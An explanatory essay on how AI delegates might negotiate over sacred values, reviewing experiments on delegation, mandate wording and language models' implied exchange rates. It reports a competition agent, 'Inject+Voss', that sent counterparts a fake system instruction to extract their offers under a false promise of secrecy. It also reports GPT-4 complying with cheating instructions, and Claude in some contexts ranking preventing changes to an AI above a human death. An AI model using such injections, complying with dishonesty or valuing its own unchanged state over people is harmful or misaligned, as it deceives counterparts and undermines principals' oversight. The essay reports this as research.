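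An ambassador sent to negotiate over the shrine would face most of these pressures at once, while also defending a religious cause. In one of the pooled experiments, explicitly linking positions to broad ideologies correlated at 0.40 with yielding less, but Druckman's other studies of ideology found much weaker effects. According to a thesis, *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, two earlier studies combined a clash of interests with a clash of ideologies, and interests explained most of the variation in the outcome, though the negotiators were only playing roles.

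Schweinsberg and colleagues give another reason to think that laboratory studies understate the risk of impasse. In more than 175 negotiation exercises, they found 3,055 uses of words that indicate agreement and only 232 of words that indicate impasse. Many exercises also penalise a failure to agree. Representatives in such exercises may have conceded partly because the wording and penalties favoured agreement.

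### When accountability softens bargaining

The figure of −0.46 comes from an experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), who called accountability "a two-edged sword". Their representatives yielded more than people who bargained for themselves. Druckman attributes this to the representatives' cooperative approach, which led them to make concessions to reach a settlement. Leaving out this experiment raises the average correlation for representation from 0.24 to 0.30.

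Gelfand and Realo tested whether the effect depends on what representatives believe is proper behavior. They paired 102 American students of European or Asian background to negotiate the terms of an advertisement. Some had to write a one-page justification to a "manager", who would evaluate them and decide how many lottery tickets they received. The others negotiated confidentially. All filled in a questionnaire that measured collectivism, meaning how far they saw themselves as part of a group and valued harmony within it.

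Among accountable pairs, the more collectivist ones were more willing to concede, reported more cooperation and earned more points. Among unaccountable pairs, the pattern reversed. Gelfand and Realo conclude that accountability pushes people towards whatever their culture treats as normal, rather than towards competition in particular. The study had only 51 pairs, and the negotiators in each pair shared an ethnic background and gender. This similarity matters for the two towns because collectivist norms favor cooperation mainly with people one regards as similar. A representative who works for harmony with a fellow citizen may feel no duty to do so with the town that shelled the cemetery.

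Sending several representatives can also weaken the pressure from constituents. *Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) confirmed that people who negotiate alone become more competitive when they have to answer to constituents, but team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports that time pressure made people less competitive when they bargained only for themselves, but did not have the same effect on those accountable to constituents. So the eastern council might settle in the last hour before a deadline, while its ambassador might not.

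An AI delegate has no salary or standing in the town to lose, so some of these pressures may not affect it. It is also likely to cost less than a human agent. Schweinsberg and colleagues note that paid agents make impasse more likely, partly because their fees use up some of the gain from a deal. If a seller would take $200 and a buyer would pay $230, any fee above $30 leaves no price that suits both. But an AI delegate still has to guess what its principal wants on anything its mandate doesn't cover, and human representatives have tended to guess that their constituents want them to bargain hard.

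### Delegating what one would not do openly

Delegation can also change a principal's own behavior. In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, compared principals who decided over repeated rounds how much to give a recipient with principals who hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible for the result and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

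Bartling and Fischbacher measured who gets blamed for an unfair decision when it can be delegated. In groups of four, the first player could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for each player, or unequally, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for two receivers. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unequal split. One randomly chosen receiver could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

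When first players chose the unequal split themselves, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from them. When first players delegated and the second player chose the unequal split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have expected this, since 56 percent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 percent when they could not. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for the unequal one. When other participants played ten rounds, receivers kept blaming mainly the second player, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

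Yet the option to delegate hardly changed how often the receivers lost out. When receivers could punish, 38 percent of groups ended with the unequal split if the first player had to decide, and 39 percent if the first player could delegate. Hamman and colleagues found a large change in outcomes, probably because their principals could hire agents repeatedly and favor those who shared little. In the other experiment, the only available delegate was a stranger whose choice the first player couldn't predict. If this explanation is right, a council that can choose among AI systems and test each one before the talks is more like Hamman's principals.

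Selfishness towards a stranger is different from firmness about a sacred value, so these experiments don't show whether shifting the blame would harden or moderate the eastern council's position. A council that would be ashamed to take money for the terrace might choose a delegate that is likely to sell it, while one that would find it awkward to reject a sincere apology face to face might choose a delegate that will reject it. Politicians sometimes make unpopular concessions through intermediaries. Bartling and Fischbacher cite Vaubel's (1986) argument that some governments borrowing from the International Monetary Fund want it to impose harsh conditions so that they can avoid responsibility for the measures.

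The principal may be able to escape some of the blame without giving up much control. In an experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher also describe, one player could take money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with a recipient. Players who took all $10, leaving the intermediary nothing to share, were punished less than players who kept the $10 from the recipient directly. A council that writes a mandate so narrow that it allows only one outcome might still be able to shift some of the blame to the delegate.

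People may shift less blame onto a machine than onto a human delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher ran a version of their experiment in which the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 percent chance of producing the unequal split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, much more than the 1.31 they took when a human delegate had chosen that split, but less than the 4.64 they took from first players who had chosen it themselves. An AI delegate that weighs offers and gives reasons is more like a person than a die is, but nobody can take points from it. It is therefore hard to predict from this experiment whether a town's citizens would blame the machine or the council for a bad deal.

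### Programming a machine in advance

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles to act for them than when they drove themselves. The experiments used social dilemmas, in which what was best for each individual conflicted with what was best for the group. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch explains that the team was surprised, because earlier work on human intermediaries had led it to expect more selfishness.

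De Melo and his co-authors attribute the result to timing, because selfish short-term rewards are less salient to people when they program a machine than when they act in the moment. Unlike the participants in Hamman and colleagues' study, who handed the decision to someone else, these participants made it themselves, in advance and in the form of a rule. The study is therefore better evidence about how people might write a mandate than about how an AI delegate would bargain under it.

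People's willingness to cooperate with a machine also depends on whom they think it serves. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found, in an online experiment with 1,198 participants, that people were considerably more generous to a machine partner, and more willing to return its favors, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. A council drafting instructions for talks with the other town's system might be more accommodating if it kept in mind the people who would drink the water.

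The finding on vehicles may well apply to water and tolls. Council members who set the terms in advance might ask for less than they would in the heat of an argument, so their delegate would moderate their position. It is much less clear that the finding applies to sacred values, because the immediate temptation is not always to be selfish. In a bad winter, the council might be tempted to accept $40 million for the terrace. Writing the rules in advance would make the money less salient and the refusal firmer, so the council's position would be harder than it would be in person. If the council is instead tempted to walk out in anger over an insult, writing the rules in advance might make it more willing to accept a tragic trade, such as the terrace for an end to the raids.

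In the lumber negotiation run by Tenbrunsel and colleagues, students who had written about their principles beforehand failed to reach a deal more often, but only when they had good alternatives to one. A council that drafts its mandate in a comfortable year, after a long debate about what the hill means, may write stricter instructions than it would insist on if it were negotiating itself.

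## How much of a sacred value survives being written into instructions?

The eastern council may know exactly how it feels about the terrace and still fail to write a mandate that makes a delegate act accordingly. An AI delegate works from text and numbers, and each way of expressing a sacred value in that form keeps some of its features and loses others. Researchers have studied how people instruct AI delegates mainly with used cars, coloured chips and dice, so we can only infer how their findings apply to sacred values.

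### One holy site and three mandates

Suppose the western town wants the terrace and could make one of three offers: 10 units of money, 100 units, or 10 units plus formal recognition that the shrine and the cemetery belong to the eastern town. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The council could write the terrace into the mandate as a weight in a sum. If it sets the weight at 50, the delegate adds up what the town receives, subtracts 50 if the terrace goes, and accepts any total above zero. Recognition counts for nothing because it has no entry in the sum. Alternatively, the council could make the terrace a red line. It could also write a conditional rule, which changes when the other side makes a symbolic concession. A simple version gives every deal that cedes the terrace a score of

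−50 − 0.2*m* + 30*r*,

where *m* is the money the western town pays for the terrace, and *r* is 1 if it grants recognition and 0 if it doesn't.

| Offer | Weight of 50 | Red line | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | −40: refuse | refuse | −52 |
| 100 units | +50: accept | refuse | −70 |
| 10 units and recognition | −40: refuse | refuse | −22 |

A delegate given the weight sells the terrace for 100 units and rates the other two offers equally. Given the red line, it treats all three offers alike. Given the conditional score, it ranks recognition first and the large payment last, which matches how absolutists reacted in the field experiments.

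A delegate's decision also depends on what having no deal is worth. If it is worth zero, a delegate using the conditional score refuses all three offers, as it would with a red line. The two instructions lead to different decisions when having no deal becomes worse. Suppose a drought lowers its value to −30. A delegate with the conditional score now accepts recognition and 10 units, because −22 is better than −30, but still refuses the 100 units. With the red line it lets the talks fail, and with the weight it still accepts only the 100 units.

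Adding recognition to the ordinary sum wouldn't fix this. If recognition earned 30 points, the third offer would rise from −40 to −10, but the 100 units would still score +50. More money always improves a deal in such a sum, so whatever finite weight the council picks, the western town can outweigh it by offering enough. An infinite weight would amount to a red line and bring back Baron and Leshner's problem of one value that outweighs everything else.

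The council also can't tell its delegate to treat all money as an insult, because the council is happy to be paid for water. The delegate has to work out what each payment is for. The western town could exploit this by offering nothing for the terrace and absurdly generous terms on the tolls.

The conditional score also assumes that the effects of money and recognition add up. Ginges and colleagues' results can't confirm this because their deals added either a material incentive or a symbolic concession, not both. Under the formula, a payment of 150 units would cancel the benefit of recognition, since 0.2 × 150 = 30. But a large payment might make the recognition look bought, so that less than 150 units would be enough to cancel its benefit. Or the recognition might make the payment inoffensive by turning it into redress for a wrong, as in the Hamas leaders' talk of an apology with compensation.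 The formula also gives 30 points to any recognition, whether or not it is sincere.

Experimenters often express a language-model negotiator's priorities as numerical weights. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), several models negotiated over a shared project, each with confidential scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum total to reach. Such scoring can imitate a red line until other gains make up for the loss. Suppose the hill is worth 60 points, water 25 and tolls 15, and the delegate must get at least 55. Without the hill it can get no more than 40, so it refuses any deal that gives the hill away. But if the western town adds a side payment worth 20 points, the total reaches 60 and the delegate gives up the hill.

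These common encodings either set a rate at which the value can be traded or forbid trading it at all. The council can also give a language model a conditional rule in ordinary sentences, such as "Never discuss money for the terrace, but if they formally recognise our rights to the shrine, bring the offer to us." The council then doesn't have to invent a rate, and its members make the final decision. The model still has to judge what counts as recognition, and it may read the sentence more literally than the council meant it.

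### Asking for a price that nobody will name

Setting a weight requires finding out what the principal values, and in an ordinary market a delegate can ask. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where employees' AI agents traded personal belongings, the AI model Claude interviewed participants about their items, their asking prices and their negotiating style. The answers shaped the instructions for each person's agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want, and so to make new kinds of markets possible.

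Asking what someone would accept in exchange for a sacred value can itself give offence, because the question is much like an offer. If asked how many units it would take for the terrace, some councillors would walk out. Others, given a form that requires a number, might type 999 to mean "never", and their delegate would then give up the terrace for 1,000 units.

A delegate could avoid the question by studying the council's past choices. Suppose the council once declined to spend $600,000 on a wall that would have cut the risk of losing the terrace to a landslide from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delegate could infer that the council values a one-percentage-point cut in that risk at less than $600,000, and therefore the whole terrace at less than $60 million ($600,000 ÷ 0.01). If it relied on this figure, it would accept an offer of $61 million, although no councillor had ever said the terrace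 was for sale.

The inference is weak for other reasons too. Baron and Leshner's participants expressed fewer protected values when a harm was small or unlikely, so a decision about a slight risk is weak evidence of how someone would decide about a certain loss. If people object to taking part in a forbidden transaction, as Baron and Spranca proposed, the council may tolerate a landslide but not a sale.

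Ginges and colleagues identify absolutists by asking whether any benefit could justify the loss, which is less provocative because it doesn't ask for a price. An interviewer could start with that question, then show the councillors complete deals and ask them to rank these alongside "no deal". The deals ranked below "no deal" would be the ones to refuse, and nobody would have to say how much money an apology is worth. The interviewer could include tragic trades, such as giving up the terrace for an end to the raids, to see whether the councillors consider them tragic or see them as bribes. But the ranking could change with the next drought, and councillors who disagree with one another would still have to decide whose ranking to use.

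### The same goal in different hands

Even after a principal settles on a goal, the result can depend on who writes the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to instruct AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided a $4,000 surplus, which neither side got if the agents failed to agree. Each person wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and one for a seller, could run as many trial negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share. For comparison, other pairs of people bargained over the same car themselves.

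Everyone had the same goal, yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. If the agents were neutral instruments, only the model's randomness should have caused variation. Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, that differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73 percent of the variation. According to Imas and colleagues, the wording of the instructions explained 63 percent, while the writers' measured characteristics, about which the agents had no information, explained about 17 percent. Gender, for instance, affected outcomes both when agents bargained and when people did, but in opposite directions.

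If personality carries over to a delegate, conviction might too, but the experiment gave everyone the same objective, so it can't show whether differences in values survive. It does show that people with the same goal got very different results. Two councils equally devoted to the hill might end up with delegates of unequal firmness because one council had a better drafter. Imas and colleagues call this drafting skill "machine fluency". They use "specification hazard" for the related danger that incomplete instructions leave an agent pursuing something other than what its principal wants.

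Unwritten norms may be especially easy to lose. Bronevetsky notes that people bargaining directly most often split the surplus evenly. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* found even splits in about 35 percent of deals between people (304 participants) and 14 percent of deals between agents (299 participants). eLLMo sells simulations of buyers and has a commercial interest in the finding, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are right, many people follow a norm when they bargain for themselves but don't pass it on to their agents. Members of the eastern council might likewise never think to write that no outsider may decide the rites at the shrine, because everyone they know takes it for granted.

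The experiment is less informative about red lines, because its instructions to participants presented strict price limits as an example of bad prompting and a detailed account of strategy and goals as an example of good prompting. That advice is sensible for selling a car, where a rigid limit can make the seller miss a profitable deal, but a council with a sacred value may want a rigid limit.

Instructions can also give a delegate an attitude that its principal doesn't have. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, and distinguished the real cost of delay to a firm from the patience written into its agent's prompt. The prompted patience, which both sides knew, accounted for 90 percent of the design-attributable variation in how the surplus was divided. An anxious council could therefore send a patient delegate,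 or send an impatient one by mistake if a clerk wrote "settle this quickly" while thinking only of the tolls.

The choice of model may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Imas and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference. Liang and Xu gave every model the same prompt and found that buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus when OpenAI's models bargained with themselves, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The results may differ because the car buyers and sellers in the Imas study wrote whole playbooks, which left less room for the models' own habits. If so, a brief mandate would give the model's developer more influence over the outcome, including on anything about the hill that the council forgot to mention.

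### Warm and dominant instructions

Advice about tone can change a negotiation's outcome even when it doesn't mention any of the issues. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 AI agents. The agents negotiated with one another 180,098 times over the price of furniture, a rental contract and a job. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and firmness).

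Agents with warmer prompts earned more points overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but they tended to have longer conversations, which were more likely to fail. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it.

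Warmth helped in the competition because the deals were worth having. The eastern council may prefer an impasse to a deal that cedes the terrace, in which case a delegate that is good at avoiding impasses could do harm. If the mandate gives the terrace a weight, a line such as "be gracious to our neighbours" might make the delegate more likely to settle near the minimum price. If the terrace is a red line, the delegate might compensate for holding firm on it by conceding more on the rites, which the mandate doesn't mention. But warm agents also asked more questions and left a better impression, and both might help a delegate obtain recognition that a colder one would never get.

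These are only possibilities, because the competition had no sacred issues. Vaccaro and colleagues also didn't assign warmth at random, and participants who chose to write warm prompts may have been better negotiators in other ways. The favorable impressions came from AI counterparts, although such ratings correlated with people's at 0.576 in a validation study. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

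The competition also revealed a danger in writing a detailed mandate. The version that best reflects the council's feelings may also do it the most harm if it leaks. "Inject+Voss", one of the agents that claimed the most value, sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one. It falsely promised that the answers would stay hidden. If the western town's delegate tried this on a delegate with a red line, it would learn only that the terrace was unavailable. From a delegate with the conditional rule, it might learn that recognition earned 30 points, and then look for the emptiest statement that would qualify.

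### Delegates, advisers and coaches

A council doesn't have to put everything into instructions if its members stay involved in the talks. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI system in a game where people traded coloured chips. An adviser recommended each move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, played one game with each kind of help and could always choose to act without it.

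Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have achieved. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 53.7 percent. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's advantage had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive. Even so, only 19 percent of participants said they would choose the delegate in another game, while 44 percent preferred the adviser, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent no AI.

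The delegate seems to have done better because nobody could edit its offers. It proposed large, uneven trades that benefited both sides, whereas people tended to make cautious one-for-one swaps. Participants sent the adviser's offers unchanged only 70.6 percent of the time, and after hearing from the coach they kept their own original offer 69.5 percent of the time. These decisions removed some of the most profitable trades.

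The same filter could protect a sacred value. The researchers assigned a value to every chip, so the players had nothing to forget or refuse to express, but the eastern council's mandate has gaps, and a councillor who reviewed the hospital deal would notice the western official's role in it. An adviser might therefore serve the council better than a delegate on anything to do with the hill, even if the council gained somewhat less overall. But the filter could also harden the council's position if a suspicious councillor rejected an unfamiliar proposal that included a sincere apology.

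The council could combine the two arrangements by letting the system settle water and tolls as a delegate and only advise on the hill. Zhu and colleagues suggest another compromise, giving the principal a period in which to veto a delegate's move. In their games with a delegate, participants used it for about 49 percent of their offers but only 26 percent of their responses, so they already kept more control over acceptance than over proposals. A councillor might do the same, since a proposal from the western town becomes a taboo trade only when someone accepts it.

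### What a vague mandate leaves unsaid

A veto protects the hill only if the council wants to know what its delegate is doing, and some principals may prefer not to know. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

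In the first study, of 597 people, those who reported their own rolls were honest about 95 percent of the time. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. When they specified which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, about half chose the honest set. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent were honest. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved much the same way. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

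Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of explicitly ordering a machine to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it. Similarly, a council that would be ashamed to write "sell the terrace" might write "reach the settlement that best secures our town's future", hoping the delegate would take the hint. If the delegate then quietly sold the terrace, the councillors could truthfully say that they had neither known about the sale nor approved it, even though they had deliberately avoided knowing.

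A mandate is written in words, though, and words gave people less deniability than the dial did. When 390 participants wrote free-text instructions for human and machine agents, they classed only about 25 percent of their own instructions as requesting any dishonesty, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40 percent, so some requests may have been veiled. There was no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

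The motive also differs. The participants gained a few cents from cheating and lost nothing they revered, whereas council members who hold the terrace sacred would be damaging something of their own. A council is more likely to be vague on purpose if its demand is pseudo-sacred, or if it is divided and some members want the money and need to hide this from the others. A devout council's vague mandate could still lead to a quiet trade if the council assumed that everyone knew what "our heritage" included.

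Once a principal drops a hint, a machine may be less likely than a person to refuse it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (Köbis et al.), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and the language model GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a similar game about tax evasion, the rates were 26 and 61 percent. The human agents often refused even though they were paid to comply. An ambassador who worships at the shrine might likewise refuse to sell the terrace, and a council that replaced the ambassador with an AI system would lose that safeguard. But all four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

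The researchers also added warnings to the instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the principal's own text, reduced cheating more than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. By analogy, a sentence forbidding outsiders any say over the shrine's rites would probably protect it better than "respect our heritage". But to write that sentence, the council would have to foresee the offer of a hospital that comes with a western official.

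## Do language models recognise sacred values, and do they put a price on them?

Even if the eastern council words its mandate carefully, its delegate has to notice when an offer touches something sacred, including when the offer seems to be about something else. It also has to refuse to trade the sacred thing for something ordinary, however much is offered. Researchers have studied both abilities mainly through questionnaires and invented dilemmas. The closest study to a direct test in negotiation is an MIT master's thesis, so most conclusions about delegates have to be inferred from the other studies.

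### Sixty trials of four models

In 2008 the psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner published dilemmas that make people choose between sacred and ordinary values. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, gave these dilemmas to four language models in April 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2. They ran each model 15 times, and each of the 60 trials included one taboo, one tragic and one routine trade-off. In one of the tragic trade-offs, the model played the head of a company that could afford to make a Chinese factory safer for its workers or to reduce the factory's pollution, but not both. The model marked its decision on a sliding scale between the two options and rated how difficult the decision was.

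| Trade-off | Mean difficulty | First option | No decision | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

In the taboo trade-offs, the first option was the sacred one, such as worker safety over higher production, and every model chose it every time. This is good evidence that the models could recognise a familiar sacred value. But most companies at least claim to put worker safety first, and the models' training data probably included many texts saying so. For a local value, such as one town's belief that a terrace where pilgrims used to camp is sacred, a model would have to learn it from the mandate.

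People find tragic trade-offs the hardest of the three kinds. On average, the models rated routine ones slightly harder than tragic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.077) and came from Claude, which rated the difficulty of routine trade-offs at 5.61 and tragic ones at 4.60. GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 trials, and Claude in only one. If the council told a delegate like Claude to refer hard decisions back to it, the delegate might refer decisions about tolls more readily than a decision to give up the terrace to end the raids.

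The models also agreed with one another more than people do. People facing these tragic trade-offs split about evenly between the options, whereas in 52 of 60 trials the models chose the first option, which in both dilemmas dealt with an immediate threat to human safety. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that the models follow a narrow moral code that prioritises such threats, and may not treat the choice as tragic. The models describe the decision as difficult but make it predictably, a contrast that the paper's title refers to.

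The comparison with people counts against the models less than it seems to, because a group of people splits evenly when its members differ, while running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times. Someone can find a choice painful and still make it the same way every time. The order of the options may also have affected the results, since the models preferred the first option in routine trade-offs too, by 26 to 3. They also leaned less strongly in tragic trade-offs than in taboo ones, averaging 2.65 against 1.48 on the sliding scale, where a lower number is closer to the first option.

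Still, all four models leaned the same way. A delegate that always puts immediate safety first would give up the terrace to end the raids, whatever the council thought. The council might agree, but many of the absolutists in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues reacted to a promise of safety as they did to money. If the council felt the same way, the delegate would have moderated the council's position.

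Dilemmas like these leave out most of what makes bargaining difficult. Nobody raised the offer after a refusal or presented the same concession under another name. The model also played the person in charge, so it never had to put a principal's view ahead of its own. It is much easier to choose safety over profit once, when the two options are side by side, than to notice forty exchanges into a negotiation that a clause about repairs gives an outsider control of the rites.

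### Sacred and mundane issues in negotiation

In the thesis *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, Chen (2025) studied simulated negotiations that combined sacred values with what Chen calls mundane interests. Chen drew on a repository of prompts for negotiating bots, counted the outcomes of two-party negotiations, and assessed how the bots handled values such as transparency and consent. The bots were very good at trading mundane interests but struggled with beliefs and values, oversimplifying the moral reasoning or obscuring cultural considerations.

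This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the thesis's abstract names no scenarios or models and gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the bots conceded too much on sacred issues, refused too much, or reached acceptable deals for poor reasons. Chen recommends that people check the results and that developers build in safeguards for important values. The finding is consistent with letting a system settle water and tolls while the council keeps control of the hill, but the abstract is too general to show how much the council would lose by delegating everything.

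### Knowing a taboo and breaking it

A model may mishandle beliefs and values because it doesn't know them, or because it knows them but doesn't use what it knows. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and wrote different kinds of question about them. A direct question might ask whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which in China suggests that his wife is unfaithful. A trap question hides the taboo in an innocent request, such as one for help planning a party where the host will hand out green hats.

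Asked in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised 95 percent of the taboos in the researchers' comparison of knowledge and behaviour. It recognised but still broke 68 percent of all the taboos tested, or about seven in ten of those it recognised. The small open model Qwen3-8B recognised but broke 63 percent. The 12 models tested gave offensive answers to between 64 and 92 percent of the trap questions across all three languages. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed closely with human graders. Most of the models were small and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the group, gave offensive answers to 87 percent of the English trap questions.

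If the eastern town's council asked its delegate whether anyone may dig in the cemetery, the delegate would say no. But the same delegate might approve a water agreement whose attached map shows a new pipe taking the cheapest route, between the graves. Testing the delegate's knowledge before the talks wouldn't reveal this problem. The council would have to test it on realistic proposals in which the sacred issue isn't labelled as sacred.

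He and colleagues also found that models tended to break more of a culture's taboos when that culture was close to the culture of the language they were using. A delegate bargaining in the towns' own language might therefore be less careful about local customs than one using a foreign language, although nobody has tested this in negotiation.

Extra training helped, but it could make a model oversensitive. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on safe answers to trap questions, its offensive answers fell from 68 to 22 percent. But its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 76 to 69 percent, because it began to react to sensitive words regardless of context. Adding questions based on a survey of values around the world to the training reduced this side effect. A delegate trained only to avoid taboos might harden the council's position by refusing a harmless change to the shrine's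 visiting hours just because the proposal mentioned the shrine.

### How researchers calculate a model's prices

The models in *Crocodile Tears* always chose the sacred option over the ordinary one, but the dilemmas didn't vary the amount of the ordinary good. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method that can estimate exchange rates for almost anything. They described 500 possible states of the world and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

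The researchers then looked for scores that would explain the choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which represents inconsistency in the answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ turns a score into a probability using the normal bell curve. If *x* scores one point more than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The scores fitted larger models better. The largest also contradicted themselves less, with under 1 percent of sampled triples forming a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

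To get an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 for lives in both the United States and Japan, and that *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as *e*<sup>2.3</sup>, or about ten, American lives. That was roughly the rate the researchers found for GPT-4o. They add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright.

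If a model's choices imply a rate of exchange between lives, they might also imply one between a shrine and a hospital. A delegate could then sincerely state that the hill is not for sale and still accept a package that is good enough in other ways. But part of this result comes from the method. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that the two are incomparable, and the logarithm in the formula rises without limit, so any score converts to some sum of money. If *N* dollars had a utility of ln(*N*) and the terrace scored 30, its calculated price would be more than $10 trillion, even if the model had turned down every sum anyone actually offered. A calculated price is therefore weak evidence that a model would sell.

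### What happens when the question changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges the earlier study's exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o compared the value of lives in pairs of countries, using 11 countries from that study. It again favoured some nationalities when a four-point scale forced it to lean one way, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale had a neutral midpoint.

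The neutral answers show that the hierarchy appeared only when GPT-4o had no way to avoid ranking people. They don't prove that it values all lives equally, since it may just have learned that this is the acceptable reply. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 24 models. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to abstract questions about values, they did so at least 48 percent of the time, and some always did. With these options available, the preferences that models still expressed better predicted their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

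Bargaining can resemble a forced choice or a question with a neutral midpoint. A delegate that must accept or refuse a final offer has no midpoint, so its forced choices are the relevant ones. If its mandate lets it refer the offer to the council, it has something like a neutral answer. The eastern council could then avoid depending on a rate that its delegate would give only when forced to choose, as long as the delegate recognises that it should refer the offer.

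Newer models give unstable rates even when the format stays the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes, both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their scores was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For saving lives compared with receiving $1 million or $100 million, the median ratio was 1.89 times as large.

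These are ratios of utility scores, so the equivalent sums of money could change by more or less. Claude was the most sensitive of the five models, with a median 3.68-fold change. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

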